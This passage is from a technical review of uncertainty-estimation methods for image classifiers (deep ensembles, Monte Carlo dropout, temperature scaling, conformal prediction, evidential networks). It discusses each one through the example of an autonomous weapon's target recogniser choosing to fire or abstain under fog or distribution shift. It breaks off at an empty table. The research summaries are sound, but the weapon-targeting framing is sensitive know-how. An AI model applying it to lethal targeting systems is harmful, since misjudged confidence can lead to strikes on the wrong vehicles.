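The first term is the actual squared error and the second is the error to expect if p were right. DC is positive for an overconfident network, negative for an underconfident one and zero for a calibrated one. Averaging M networks with equal weights gives

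DC(p̄) = mean of DC(pᵢ) − 2 × E[variance of the pᵢ]

If every member has a DC of zero and any two of them ever disagree, the ensemble is underconfident. The effect was large in an experiment on CIFAR-100:

| Networks | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, uncorrected | 0.708 | 0.098 |
| Ensemble of these | 0.784 | 0.059 |
| Individual, each temperature-scaled | 0.708 | 0.021 |
| Ensemble of these | 0.784 | 0.132 |
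| Uncorrected ensemble, temperature-scaled after averaging | 0.784 | 0.034 |

Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, reached the same conclusion and recommended fitting the correction to the ensemble's output instead of to each member. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) found that applying a single temperature to all members before averaging works about as well, if the developer chooses it for the ensemble as a whole. McAfee and Barnes saw the same effect with their 100 networks. The ensembles were more accurate than every member but had a worse ECE than almost all of them, and temperature scaling largely corrected this.

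A weapon with an underconfident ensemble abstains too often, which is safer than abstaining too rarely. Temperature scaling corrects this by raising confidence, since the best temperature in Rahaman and Thiery's experiments was always below 1. However, a temperature chosen on clean data could increase overconfidence in conditions where the ensemble is already overconfident, as Zamyatin and colleagues' ensemble was under heavy distortion.

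Averaging networks' predictions can worsen calibration under shift. Rahaman and Thiery trained networks on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with mixup, which blends pairs of training images and tends to make networks underconfident. On noisy test images, the individual networks had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.066, while the ensemble's was 0.151. Scaling the averaged predictions reduced the ensemble's ECE to 0.017. The right correction under shift therefore depends on how the members were trained, and testing only on clean images may not reveal it.

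These findings are consistent with the 2019 benchmark. Strong distortion usually makes individual networks overconfident, and averaging their predictions lowers confidence, but often not by enough. Rahaman and Thiery found that overconfidence grew with distance from the training images even though the ensemble's entropy also grew. In the satellite-image tests of *Beyond Accuracy*, ensembles still had large calibration errors under heavy simulated cloud.

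Ensembles can also be overconfident without any deliberate shift. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), an ensemble of ten networks predicted the results of simulated car crashes with error ranges that were much too narrow. Monte Carlo dropout with learned dropout rates gave wide enough ranges with a tenth as much training, though its predictions were less accurate.

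### Is dropout Bayesian?

A Bayesian neural network averages its predictions over a probability distribution of possible weights, called the posterior, rather than using a single set of weights. Where the training data leave the weights undetermined, the predictions vary and uncertainty rises. Calculating the posterior exactly is impractical for large networks. Gal and Ghahramani showed that training with dropout before every weight layer is mathematically equivalent to approximating the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a statistical model that assigns probabilities to whole functions. Dropout takes little computation, and this result gave a theoretical justification for using it to estimate uncertainty.

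Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that MC dropout approximates Bayesian inference too poorly to be called Bayesian. In their analysis, dropout can only sample copies of the trained network in which each weight either keeps its trained value or becomes zero. In their example with ten weights, none of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible networks matched the true function, so dropout assigned that function zero probability. The spread of the samples also depends on a dropout rate that users set by hand, often to maximise accuracy.

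Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, fitted small networks to a simple curve with a gap in the middle of the training data. A Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network both became less certain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but dropout's uncertainty stayed about the same everywhere. Combining several dropout networks trained from different random starts came closer to the right pattern, but this is an ensemble and takes as much computation as one.

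Results on images are less discouraging. In Zamyatin and colleagues' experiment, disagreement between dropout passes quadrupled under distortion. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) tested object detectors on pictures in unfamiliar styles, using dropout and a related sampling method that performed about equally well. For one detector, entropy nearly doubled on pictures of tattoos, from 0.80 to 1.57, while its detection score fell by about 76%. Entropy also rose for other detectors, but they still seemed overconfident.

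Djupskås and colleagues want more experiments before anyone rejects dropout. But *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) also found that dropout's uncertainty estimates were sensitive to the dropout rate and training length, and that the method consistently had difficulty detecting unfamiliar inputs. A designer who relies on it would have to test each network and dropout rate separately.

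Deep ensembles aren't strictly Bayesian either, but they outperform many methods with a stronger theoretical claim to being Bayesian, so that label isn't enough to decide which method to use. McAfee and Barnes explain that ensembles fall short of being strictly Bayesian because each member sits at a local peak of the posterior and adding more members doesn't recover the whole distribution.

### Cost on a small platform

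According to Ovadia and colleagues, an ensemble of k networks needs k times the computation and storage of one network, while dropout with k passes needs k times the computation but stores only one network. Suppose a network occupies 100 megabytes and takes 20 milliseconds per image. Five ensemble members run one after another need 500 megabytes and 0.1 seconds. Dropout with 128 passes needs 100 megabytes and 2.6 seconds, in which a vehicle at 60 km/h travels more than 40 metres. Five passes would take 0.1 seconds, and Ovadia and colleagues found diminishing returns beyond about five.

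Gal and Ghahramani point out that Monte Carlo dropout's passes can run in parallel, so the method takes no longer than a single prediction. This requires spare processing capacity, which small devices may not have (*Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, 2022). An ensemble may also be too large for a device's memory. *TCUQ* (2025), a study of uncertainty methods for microcontrollers, uses ensembles of five networks as a comparison and separately labels configurations that don't fit on the chip.

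A weapon could avoid some of the computation, because it needs the full average only when it might act. With five networks and a threshold of 0.9, the software could rule out "tank" after a single pass if the first network gives it less than 0.5, because the average would stay below the threshold even if the other four all gave it 1.

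## Temperature scaling and conformal prediction: corrections fitted on held-out data

Unlike ensembles and dropout, which change how a network produces its probabilities, temperature scaling and conformal prediction leave the network unchanged and correct its output afterwards. The correction takes almost no computing time. The developer fits it on a calibration set, a collection of labelled images kept out of training. If those images all show vehicles in clear air, the correction is fitted to clear air, and neither method in its basic form adjusts it for fog.

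### One temperature for every image

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

p(k) = exp(z(k)/T) / Σⱼ exp(z(j)/T)

For logits of 4, 1 and 0, the confidence is 0.94 at T = 1 and 0.74 at T = 2, so a weapon with an abstention threshold of 0.9 would act at the lower temperature and abstain at the higher one. The developer finds T in three steps:

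1. Run the trained network on the calibration set and store the logits.
2. Calculate the average log loss on those images for different values of T.
3. Keep the T with the lowest loss and use it for every later image.

Guo and colleagues report that the search for the temperature takes about ten iterations, or a fraction of a second. Dividing an image's logits by a positive temperature keeps them in the same order, so the network's answer never changes.

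Temperature scaling works very well on clean data. Guo and colleagues tested it on a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, where it reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. They also tried matrix scaling, which fits about 10,000 parameters for 100 classes, while temperature scaling fits one. Matrix scaling overfitted the calibration set and raised the ECE to 25.5%. With only one parameter, temperature scaling can hardly overfit, but it also can't treat foggy images differently from clear ones. Guo and colleagues state that their results assume the training, calibration and test images come from the same distribution.

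### Why clear air and fog need different temperatures

Take an invented network that chooses between "military" and "civilian" and always gives its answer a logit 4 higher than the alternative, in clear air and in fog. Its uncorrected confidence is 0.98. It is right 95% of the time in clear air and 70% of the time in fog. The best temperature then depends on the weather in the calibration set:

| Calibration set | Best T | Confidence after scaling | Confidence minus accuracy, clear air | Confidence minus accuracy, fog |
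|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 1.36 | 0.95 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Fog | 4.72 | 0.70 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Half of each | 2.58 | 0.825 | −0.125 | +0.125 |

With the clear-air temperature and a threshold of 0.9, the weapon acts on every foggy image and is wrong 30% of the time. With either of the other temperatures, it never acts. Fitting the temperature on the mixed calibration set makes the network perfectly calibrated on average but miscalibrated in both kinds of weather. Real fog usually lowers confidence by narrowing the gap between the logits, but accuracy often falls further.

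Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, traced the problem to the ratio of wrong to right answers in the calibration set. When they changed this ratio by resampling the same ImageNet photographs, temperature scaling worked worse on clean test images the further the ratio moved from its original value. A network in fog makes more mistakes than it did on the calibration set, so it needs a different T. On six variants of ImageNet, temperature scaling always reduced the ECE of their main network, but the remaining ECE ranged from 1.7% on the easiest variant to 42.6% on photographs chosen to fool a similar network, with 15.8% on sketches.

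Two groups have tried to choose a better temperature without labels from the new conditions. Zou and colleagues fit a second temperature on a set with ten wrong answers for every right one, then blend the two temperatures according to how far average confidence has fallen. This cut the ECE from 15.8% to 10.4% on sketches, but only from 42.6% to 38.1% on the photographs chosen to fool networks. Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, distort the calibration images at several strengths, fit a temperature at each, and use the one from the strength where average confidence is closest to that on the new images.

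Both approaches need a batch of images from the new conditions, and both use average confidence to judge how much conditions have changed. Relying on average confidence is risky when the change is an unfamiliar type of tank. Su and colleagues found that new subtypes lower confidence less than distortion does for the same loss of accuracy. A temperature chosen by matching confidence would therefore probably be too low.

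### A test on eight tasks

Most studies of calibration under shift use artificial distortions. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, used changes that occur in practice, such as a new scanner or a new hospital:

| Task | Classes | What changes | Calibration images | Shifted test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 (animals) | 17 | subtypes | 6,630 | 1,700 |
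| Entity30 (general categories) | 30 | subtypes | not listed | not listed |
| iCam (wildlife cameras) | 182 | location, class mix | 7,314 | 57,752 |
| DomainNet (photographs to sketches, clip art and others) | 345 | image type, class mix | 24,182 | 124,702 |
| EMBED (mammograms) | 4 | scanner | 43,055 | 152,996 |
| CXR (chest X-rays) | 2 | scanner, patients, class mix | 23,086 | 25,000 |
| RETINA (eye disease) | 5 | scanner, patients, class mix | 10,715 | 5,406 |
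| CameLyon (tissue slides) | 2 | staining | 30,244 | 119,958 |

They trained 420 models, 240 from random starting weights and 180 by fine-tuning foundation models, which are large networks already trained on broad collections of images. They compared five training methods and ten corrections applied after training. None of the tasks uses thermal or radar images. The mammogram task, in which only the scanner changes, is probably the closest to giving a target recogniser a new camera.

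Two of the training methods discourage extreme confidence. Label smoothing lowers the target probability for the correct class slightly below 1. With four classes and the study's setting, the targets become 0.9625 for the correct class and 0.0125 for each of the others. Entropy regularisation penalises predictions that put nearly all the probability on one class. Without a correction after training, models trained with both methods had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and on Living17 and Entity30 their ECE was half that of ordinary training. Neither method was as consistent alone. With a correction after training, the choice of training method no longer made a consistent difference.

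For single models, adding unrelated images to the calibration set helped most. Roschewitz and colleagues added about one photograph of a texture for every ten ordinary calibration images and gave each photograph a target of equal probability for every class. This improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks, even for medical scans, which look nothing like the textures. Temperature scaling with these images did at least as well as a more elaborate method, designed for shifted data, that sets a separate temperature for each image. A method that adjusts the temperature by each image's distance from the training data gave mixed results.

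In temperature scaling, the unrelated images can affect only the single number T. In the example above, suppose the developer adds 100 textures to 1,000 clear-air images and the network is as confident on the textures as on everything else. The best T rises from 1.36 to 1.74, and the confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.91. The overconfidence in fog shrinks from 0.25 to 0.21, but the network is now underconfident by 0.04 in clear air. Roschewitz and colleagues found a similar trade-off on five of their eight tasks, where corrections that did better on shifted images did worse on clean ones. The trade-off is reasonable for a weapon, since too little confidence in good weather leads to extra abstentions. But a developer who compares corrections only on clean test images would reject the one that works better under shift.

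Fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, whichever correction was applied. The gain comes from the earlier training rather than from size, because larger models trained from scratch tended to be worse calibrated, and a network of the same size and design was better calibrated when it started from foundation-model weights. Correction still helped these models, and temperature scaling with unrelated images gave them the best average of clean and shifted calibration on six of the eight tasks.

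Rahaman and Thiery recommended scaling after averaging, because averaging calibrated networks makes the ensemble underconfident. Roschewitz and colleagues, who built ensembles of three models, confirmed this for clean data on five tasks, but under shift their ensembles were better calibrated when they scaled the members first. The underconfidence from averaging probably offsets some of the overconfidence that shift causes. Adding unrelated images as well often made the ensembles worse, perhaps because it lowers confidence too far. The best results overall came from ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models, with each model scaled by its own ordinary temperature.

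### From a confidence to a set of classes

Conformal prediction doesn't try to make the confidence accurate. Its promise concerns set coverage, the share of cases in which its set of classes contains the true one. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed the approach in the 1990s. The version in common use, split conformal prediction, uses a calibration set separate from the training data. With 99 calibration images and a target of at most 10% misses, it works like this:

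1. For each calibration image, calculate a score that is high when the network does badly, such as 1 minus the probability of the true class.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest, q. The general rule is to take number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of scores and α the allowed share of misses.
3. For a new image, put every class with 1 − p(k) ≤ q into the set.

If q is 0.85, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.15. For the logits 4, 1 and 0, only the top class is included. An image with probabilities of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10 gets a set of two classes. A weapon could abstain whenever the set does not contain exactly one class.

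The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every order of the 99 calibration scores and the new score is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list. It is at or below q exactly when it is among the 90 smallest, which has probability 90/100. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) give the proof in this form in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. The proof makes no assumption about the network, so even a poor classifier's sets have the promised coverage, though they may be too large to be useful.

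The conformal coverage guarantee applies across all images, not specifically to those on which the weapon acts. Suppose 60 of 100 images get a prediction set with one class and 40 get a set with two, and the ten sets that omit the true class are all single-class sets. Coverage is the guaranteed 90%, but a weapon that acts only on single-class sets has a selective risk of 10/60, or 17%.

Exchangeability can also fail when the weather stays the same. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, predicted the remaining life of aircraft engines from sensor readings, with a target coverage of 95%. With split conformal prediction, set coverage on unseen engines was 96% when they kept the training and calibration engines separate, but 90% when readings from the same engine appeared in both sets.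 In the worst-covered range of remaining life, this mixing lowered coverage from 90% to 78%. The calibration scores were too low because readings are easier to predict when they come from an engine in the training data. The same would happen to a target recogniser if frames from one video of one tank went into both sets.

Changed conditions reduce coverage far more. In Lawal and colleagues' study of seven engineering datasets, the conformal methods' prediction sets contained the true value at least 94.6% of the time on clean data. In the hardest conditions, such as ship speeds above the training range or a new type of engine fault, split conformal prediction averaged 48% coverage. The study predicted numbers, but coverage falls for the same reason with images, because a threshold learned from small errors is too strict when errors grow.

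### Weighting the calibration images

If the calibration set contains some foggy images and the new front has more fog, the foggy images should count for more. Tibshirani and colleagues give each calibration image the weight

w(x) = (density of x in the new conditions) / (density of x in the calibration conditions)

and set q at the score where the accumulated weight reaches 90% of the total. The total includes the weight of the new image itself, which the method treats as having an infinite score because its true class is unknown. With the correct weights, the original guarantee holds again under covariate shift. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction (2024)* describes a version for prior shift, in which the weights are ratios of class frequencies. If the share of military vehicles falls from one half to one tenth, military images get a weight of 0.2 and civilian ones 1.8.

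Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on NASA measurements of noise from wing sections. Ordinary conformal intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time without shift and 82.2% with it, and weighting with the true ratio restored 90.8%. The results varied more from trial to trial, because heavy weights leave fewer calibration cases that really count. A common formula for this effective sample size is

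n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

Suppose 20 of 100 calibration images are foggy and the new front has fog half the time. If fog is the only difference, each foggy image gets a weight of 2.5 and each clear one 0.625, which gives the 100 images an effective sample size of 64. If only 5 are foggy and the new front has fog 95% of the time, each foggy image gets a weight of 19 and the effective sample size falls below 6. A new foggy image then carries 19/119, or 16%, of the total weight, which leaves the calibration images with 84%, short of the required 90%. The method therefore includes every class in the set, and the weapon abstains.

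Lawal and colleagues found that weighted conformal prediction abstained on 85% of cases in the hardest conditions. When it did make predictions, coverage usually stayed near the 95% target, but on a concrete-strength dataset it made predictions for only 3% of cases and covered 67% of those. Under milder shifts, using the exact weights did not reduce abstention, so the main cause was the shortage of relevant calibration data.

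The guarantee is also an average over many possible calibration sets, so someone with just one set may get worse coverage. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift (2026)* studies guarantees that hold for a single set with high probability. In one of its examples, the weight is about 21 for a small group of inputs and about 0.99 for the rest, and bounds based on the largest weight treat the calibration set as if it were 21 times smaller.

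Estimating the weights requires a large collection of unlabelled images from the new conditions, which a unit may not have when it arrives at a new front. Density ratios are also harder to estimate for images than for the wing data, which has only five measurements per case. No weighting helps if the same image now corresponds to a different object, for example because a tank in fog looks the way a truck did in clear air.

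### Learning from each result

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, need no density ratio and assume nothing about how conditions change. Their method adjusts the allowed share of misses after every prediction:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ × (α − err(t))

Here α is the target share of misses, α(t) is the value in use at step t, err(t) is 1 if the last set missed the true class and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With a target of 0.1 and the γ of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, a miss lowers α(t) by 0.0045 and makes the next sets larger. A hit raises α(t) by 0.0005, so the changes cancel out when one set in ten misses.

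The proof relies on α(t) staying within narrow limits. If it drops below 0, the set contains every class and can't miss, so α(t) rises again, and the reverse happens above 1. Over T predictions the share of misses therefore can't differ from the target by more than

(max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (Tγ)

With the values above, this is 181/T, so guaranteeing a miss rate within one percentage point of the target takes 18,100 labelled cases, and within five points 3,620. The method usually adapts faster than this worst case. In a test on share prices, it kept coverage near 90% through the 2008 financial crisis, while a fixed threshold did not. But the guarantee applies only to the long-run average miss rate, and a large γ can make the sets swing between too small and too large.

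The true answer for a share-price prediction is available the next day, but a weapon seldom gets one. If it abstains and passes a vehicle by, probably no one ever checks what the vehicle was. If it fires, someone might identify the wreck, but perhaps days later, or never if it is behind enemy lines. Using labels only from engaged vehicles would also exclude the images on which the weapon abstained, and each error the method learned from could be a strike on the wrong vehicle. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts (2022)* presents a method that adapts to changes in the size of the shift and removes several assumptions behind the earlier paper's stronger results, but the method still needs the true answers.

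### How much set coverage a shift can cost

Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, a study partly funded by the US Army Research Office, ask what can be guaranteed with unlabelled images from the new conditions. They assume that the mix of classes stays the same and that the images of each class change by a limited amount. The simplest method they analyse treats the network's own answers on the new images as the true labels and calculates q from those. They prove that

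set coverage ≥ 1 − α − R − Lρ

R is the network's average loss on the original data, where an image counts 0 if the true class leads by at least one logit, 1 if it doesn't lead, and between 0 and 1 otherwise. L limits how fast that lead can change as the image changes, and ρ is the average distance by which the images of each class have moved. If α is 0.2, R is 0.05 and Lρ is 0.15, the set coverage is at least 60%. A unit could measure R before deployment, but it would have to assume ρ, since measuring how far the images of each class have moved requires labels.

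Siahkali and colleagues then tested several methods on noisy images, with a coverage target of 80%. The table gives set coverage and the average number of classes per set at the strongest noise they report for each dataset. MNIST consists of handwritten digits. The "partly random labels" method replaces the network's answer with a random class when the network is uncertain, which raises q.

| How q was calculated | MNIST (10 classes) | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) |
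|---|---|---|---|
| Original calibration set | 23.9%, 0.41 | 30.0%, 0.83 | 56.0%, 5.01 |
| Network's own answers | 33.4%, 0.80 | 29.1%, 0.79 | 26.4%, 0.81 |
| Partly random labels | 52.5%, 2.27 | 78.4%, 4.84 | 86.1%, 24.56 |
| True labels from the new conditions | 80.3%, 5.52 | 80.0%, 5.06 | 79.7%, 17.05 |

An average set size below one means that some sets are empty because no class reached the threshold. On MNIST, with the original calibration set, at least 59% of the sets were empty, which would make a weapon abstain. The CIFAR-10 result is more worrying because the sets contained 83 classes per 100 images, about as many as under mild noise, but only 30 of those classes were correct. Siahkali and colleagues prove that when q comes from the network's own answers, the average set size stays at about 0.8 however large the shift is, so set size cannot be used to detect the shift.

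On CIFAR-10, calibrating with partly random labels brought the prediction sets' coverage close to the target, but the average set contained almost five of the ten classes. Calibrating with true labels from the new conditions did not make the sets any smaller. At this level of noise, a weapon that acted only on single-class sets would probably abstain most of the time if its sets were large enough to reach the target coverage.

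## Evidential networks: how they work and what their uncertainty means

Temperature scaling and conformal prediction work best with labelled images from the new conditions, and deep ensembles need several networks. Evidential networks are meant to detect unfamiliar conditions with one network and one forward pass. For each image, they output a confidence and a separate measure of how little evidence supports it. A weapon could in principle use both numbers to distinguish a blurred view of a familiar vehicle from a vehicle unlike anything in its training set.

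### From evidence to vacuity

An evidential network has the same layers as an ordinary classifier, but it doesn't apply softmax to the logits. Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, describe the usual calculation for K classes:

1. A function that never gives negative values, such as ReLU, turns the logit of each class into evidence e(k).
2. Adding one gives the Dirichlet parameter of the class, α(k) = e(k) + 1.
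3. The sum of the parameters is the total strength, S = Σₖ α(k).
4. The probability of class k is α(k)/S, and the vacuity is K/S.

A Dirichlet distribution assigns probabilities to whole sets of class probabilities. With no evidence, every parameter is 1, every possible set is equally likely and the vacuity is 1. Evidence acts like a count of past examples. As it accumulates, the distribution narrows and the vacuity approaches 0. Here are three invented outputs for the classes tank, truck and car:

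| Evidence | Dirichlet parameters | S | Confidence | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27, 0, 0 | 28, 1, 1 | 30 | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| 13.5, 13.5, 0 | 14.5, 14.5, 1 | 30 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.3, 1.1, 1.1 | 3.5 | 0.37 | 0.86 |

A weapon with an abstention threshold of 0.9 would act only on the first image. The second image has plenty of evidence, but it is split between tank and truck, which suggests that the image is ambiguous. The third has hardly any evidence for any class, which suggests that the vehicle is unfamiliar.

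If the weapon already has a confidence threshold, vacuity adds less protection than the table suggests. No Dirichlet parameter is below 1, so

confidence ≤ 1 − vacuity × (K − 1)/K

With three classes, a confidence of 0.9 is possible only if the vacuity is 0.15 or less. The confidence threshold therefore already stops the weapon whenever vacuity is high, and vacuity mainly helps decide what to do after abstaining. The dangerous case is an unfamiliar vehicle for which the network produces a lot of evidence for one class, because confidence is then high and vacuity is low.

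### How training sets the evidence

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir introduced the best-known evidential loss in 2018. Let y(k) be 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and let p(k) = α(k)/S. For one image,

loss = Σₖ (y(k) − p(k))² + Σₖ p(k)(1 − p(k))/(S + 1) + λ × KL[Dir(α̃) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1)]

The first two terms add up to the expected squared error when the class probabilities are drawn from the network's Dirichlet distribution. The third term is a penalty whose weight, λ, starts small and rises early in training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. α̃ is the list of Dirichlet parameters with the true class's parameter reset to 1, so the penalty applies only to evidence for wrong classes.

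For the first image in the table, if the vehicle is a tank, the penalty is zero and the loss is 0.011. If it is a truck, the loss is 1.81 plus 4.1 × λ. Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, point out that the loss does not limit evidence for the right class. Raising the evidence for a real tank from 27 to 270 lowers the loss from 0.011 to 0.0001, so training pushes the network to inflate its features and weights. Tang and colleagues argue that such a network gives large amounts of evidence even to random noise. It might do the same for an unfamiliar truck with a few tank-like features.

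Evidential networks also struggle to learn from training images to which they assign very little evidence. Training adjusts a class's logit in proportion to how fast the evidence changes with that logit. Pandey and colleagues prove that this rate falls to zero along with the evidence, for all three functions commonly used to convert logits into evidence. The network therefore learns nothing from a training image that gets no evidence for any class. These could be the few images of snow-covered tanks in the training set, which a developer would most want the network to learn from. Pandey and colleagues use this to explain why an evidential network with ReLU reached only about 36% accuracy on CIFAR-100, far below an ordinary softmax network.

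### Why more data doesn't remove the uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as the training set grows. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman argued in 2022 that evidential training doesn't guarantee this. The underlying difficulty is that training images are labelled with their class, but not with how uncertain the network ought to be. For fixed class probabilities, the second term of the loss above always falls as S rises, so the expected squared error alone would push the network towards complete certainty, even with only a handful of training images. Only the penalty can hold S down, and the developer chooses the penalty's weight.

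*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an evidential network should report how much the prediction for an image depends on which training data the developer happened to collect. The standard for comparison is the spread of predictions that ordinary networks would give for that image if each were trained on a new training set of the same size. The paper proves that without a penalty, one family of losses allows complete certainty as a best solution, while another usually has many equally good solutions with different amounts of uncertainty. With a penalty, λ fixes a total "uncertainty budget" for the training images.

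Another test of this used simulated data with two classes, and the reference was the spread across 100 ordinary networks, each trained on a resampled training set. The evidential networks' uncertainty differed substantially from that spread, both where there was training data and where there was none. Changing λ by orders of magnitude didn't reduce the difference much.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, calculate exactly what several evidential losses train a network to output. Their Theorem 5.1 leads to lasting uncertainty in four steps, given here for the usual starting parameters of 1:

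1. On a single labelled image, the loss is lowest when every Dirichlet parameter is 1, except that the labelled class gets an extra 1/λ.
2. Identical images can have different labels. If 60% of the grey blobs in fog are tanks and 40% are trucks, the best compromise gives "tank" an extra 0.6/λ and "truck" an extra 0.4/λ. In general the target is Dir(1 + η(x)/λ), where η(x) is the list of true class probabilities for image x.
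3. Those probabilities add up to 1, so S = K + 1/λ for every such image, and the vacuity is K/(K + 1/λ).
4. The number of training images appears nowhere in the formula. More data brings the network closer to the target but doesn't move the target.

With three classes, the formula gives these values for a tank that no one could mistake for anything else:

| λ | S | Vacuity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
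| 0.1 | 13 | 0.23 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 103 | 0.029 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 1,003 | 0.003 | 0.998 |
| 0.0001 | 10,003 | 0.0003 | 0.9998 |

At λ = 0.1, a weapon with a threshold of 0.9 would never act on such a tank, even if the training set contained a million of them. The network's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty also depends on λ, although the ambiguity of an image does not depend on how a developer trains the network.

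The theorem assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to reach the target. The simple formula holds for losses built on the log loss. Squared error also has a fixed target, but no short formula for it. Shen and colleagues also analyse the 2018 loss with a penalty on all the evidence, while the original penalty leaves out the true class. With the original penalty, the evidence for an unmistakable tank has no finite target and can keep growing. Vacuity does not measure how many tanks the network has seen in either version.

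Shen and colleagues also found errors in the 2022 paper by Bengs and colleagues. Two of its proofs treat the entropy of a distribution concentrated on a single point as 0 when it is minus infinity, and one of the theorems no longer holds after correction. The main concern remains, and is stronger, because Theorem 5.1 implies that the uncertainty persists for every positive λ, not only for large ones.

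In a second paper, published in 2023, Bengs and colleagues argued that there is virtually no proper scoring rule for distributions over probabilities, so no loss of the usual kind trains a network to represent its epistemic uncertainty accurately. Shen and colleagues reply that this result covers only losses that score the distribution against individual labels. They argue that a network can instead learn to match a meaningful target distribution if a developer can construct one first, and they construct theirs from an ensemble.

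### Distances and directions

A weapon may also need to estimate quantities such as a target's distance or direction. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues adapted evidential learning to numbers in 2020. Their network has four outputs, γ, ν, α and β, which describe a distribution over the mean and variance of the quantity. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, set out the method and its problems. The prediction is γ, and the two uncertainties, as variances, are

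aleatoric = β/(α − 1)

epistemic = β/(ν(α − 1))

For a true value y, the loss is

loss = −ln t(y) + λ × |y − γ| × (2ν + α)

where t is the probability density that the four outputs imply for y, a bell curve with heavy tails called Student's t-distribution. The second term penalises a network for having a lot of evidence behind a bad prediction.

β and ν affect the width of the curve only through β(1 + ν)/ν. If α is 2, then ν = 1 with β = 1 gives the same curve as ν = 0.1 with β ≈ 0.18. Both uncertainties are 1 in the first case, but in the second the aleatoric uncertainty is about 0.18 and the epistemic uncertainty about 1.8. No measurement can distinguish the two cases, and the penalty favours the smaller ν whatever the data.

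Meinert and colleagues investigated why the method still tends to give sensible-looking results. They trained 50 networks on 1,000 noisy points from a simple curve. The networks' epistemic uncertainty was high outside the range of the training data, as it should be. Early in training, large errors reduce ν quickly, but this effect weakens as the predictions improve. The final epistemic uncertainty therefore mostly reflects how quickly the network learned each part of the curve. The aleatoric estimate peaked at about 0.7, although the noise had a standard deviation of 3 everywhere. Meinert and colleagues conclude that only relative changes in the epistemic value are meaningful.

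*Von Mises Based Uncertainty Quantification for Closely Spaced Automotive Radar Targets* (2026) compares this approach with deep ensembles on car radar, where a network estimates the directions of objects that are close together. Both use the same layers to extract features from the radar signal, which makes the comparison fairer. But the ensemble members describe each direction with a von Mises distribution, a bell curve for angles, while the evidential network uses Student's t-distribution. A difference in their results could therefore come from the choice of distribution as well as the method of estimating uncertainty. The evidential network uses Amini and colleagues' formulation, so it also has the problem with ν and β.

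Ensembles and evidential networks can both be far from calibrated when predicting molecular properties. *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) reports results for intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. Intervals from ensembles of five networks contained it 34% to 84% of the time, depending on the dataset. Intervals from a single evidential network, tested on a subset of the datasets, contained it 41% to 81% of the time. The ensemble members predicted a value but no noise level, so their intervals probably reflected only the disagreement between members, which would make them too narrow.

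### Detecting unfamiliar images

Total evidence can still help rank images from familiar to unfamiliar, even if its value has no absolute meaning. Softmax discards this total. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.94, and so do logits of 0, −3 and −4. But a network that uses exponentials to calculate evidence gets a total of 58 in the first case and 1.1 in the second. If unfamiliar objects tend to produce small totals, the network can flag them. Shen and colleagues note that energy-based models, an existing type of detector, do almost the same thing without a Dirichlet distribution. When they replaced the evidential losses with a simple squared error that encourages the same totals, detection hardly changed.

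Their experiments support this interpretation. As they trained networks on more images, accuracy rose but the reported epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. They also varied λ from 0.1 to 0.0001 on CIFAR-10, and networks with smaller values detected unfamiliar images better. By the formula above, those values also bring confidence on clear, familiar images close to 1.

The next table gives their AUROC for distinguishing familiar from unfamiliar images by epistemic uncertainty, where 0.5 is chance. The damaged images are copies of the familiar test images with blur, scrambled pixels or changed contrast. One of the two distilled networks learned to imitate an ensemble, and the other learned to imitate the passes of a dropout network.

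| Training set and method | House numbers | Clothing | Other photographs | Damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
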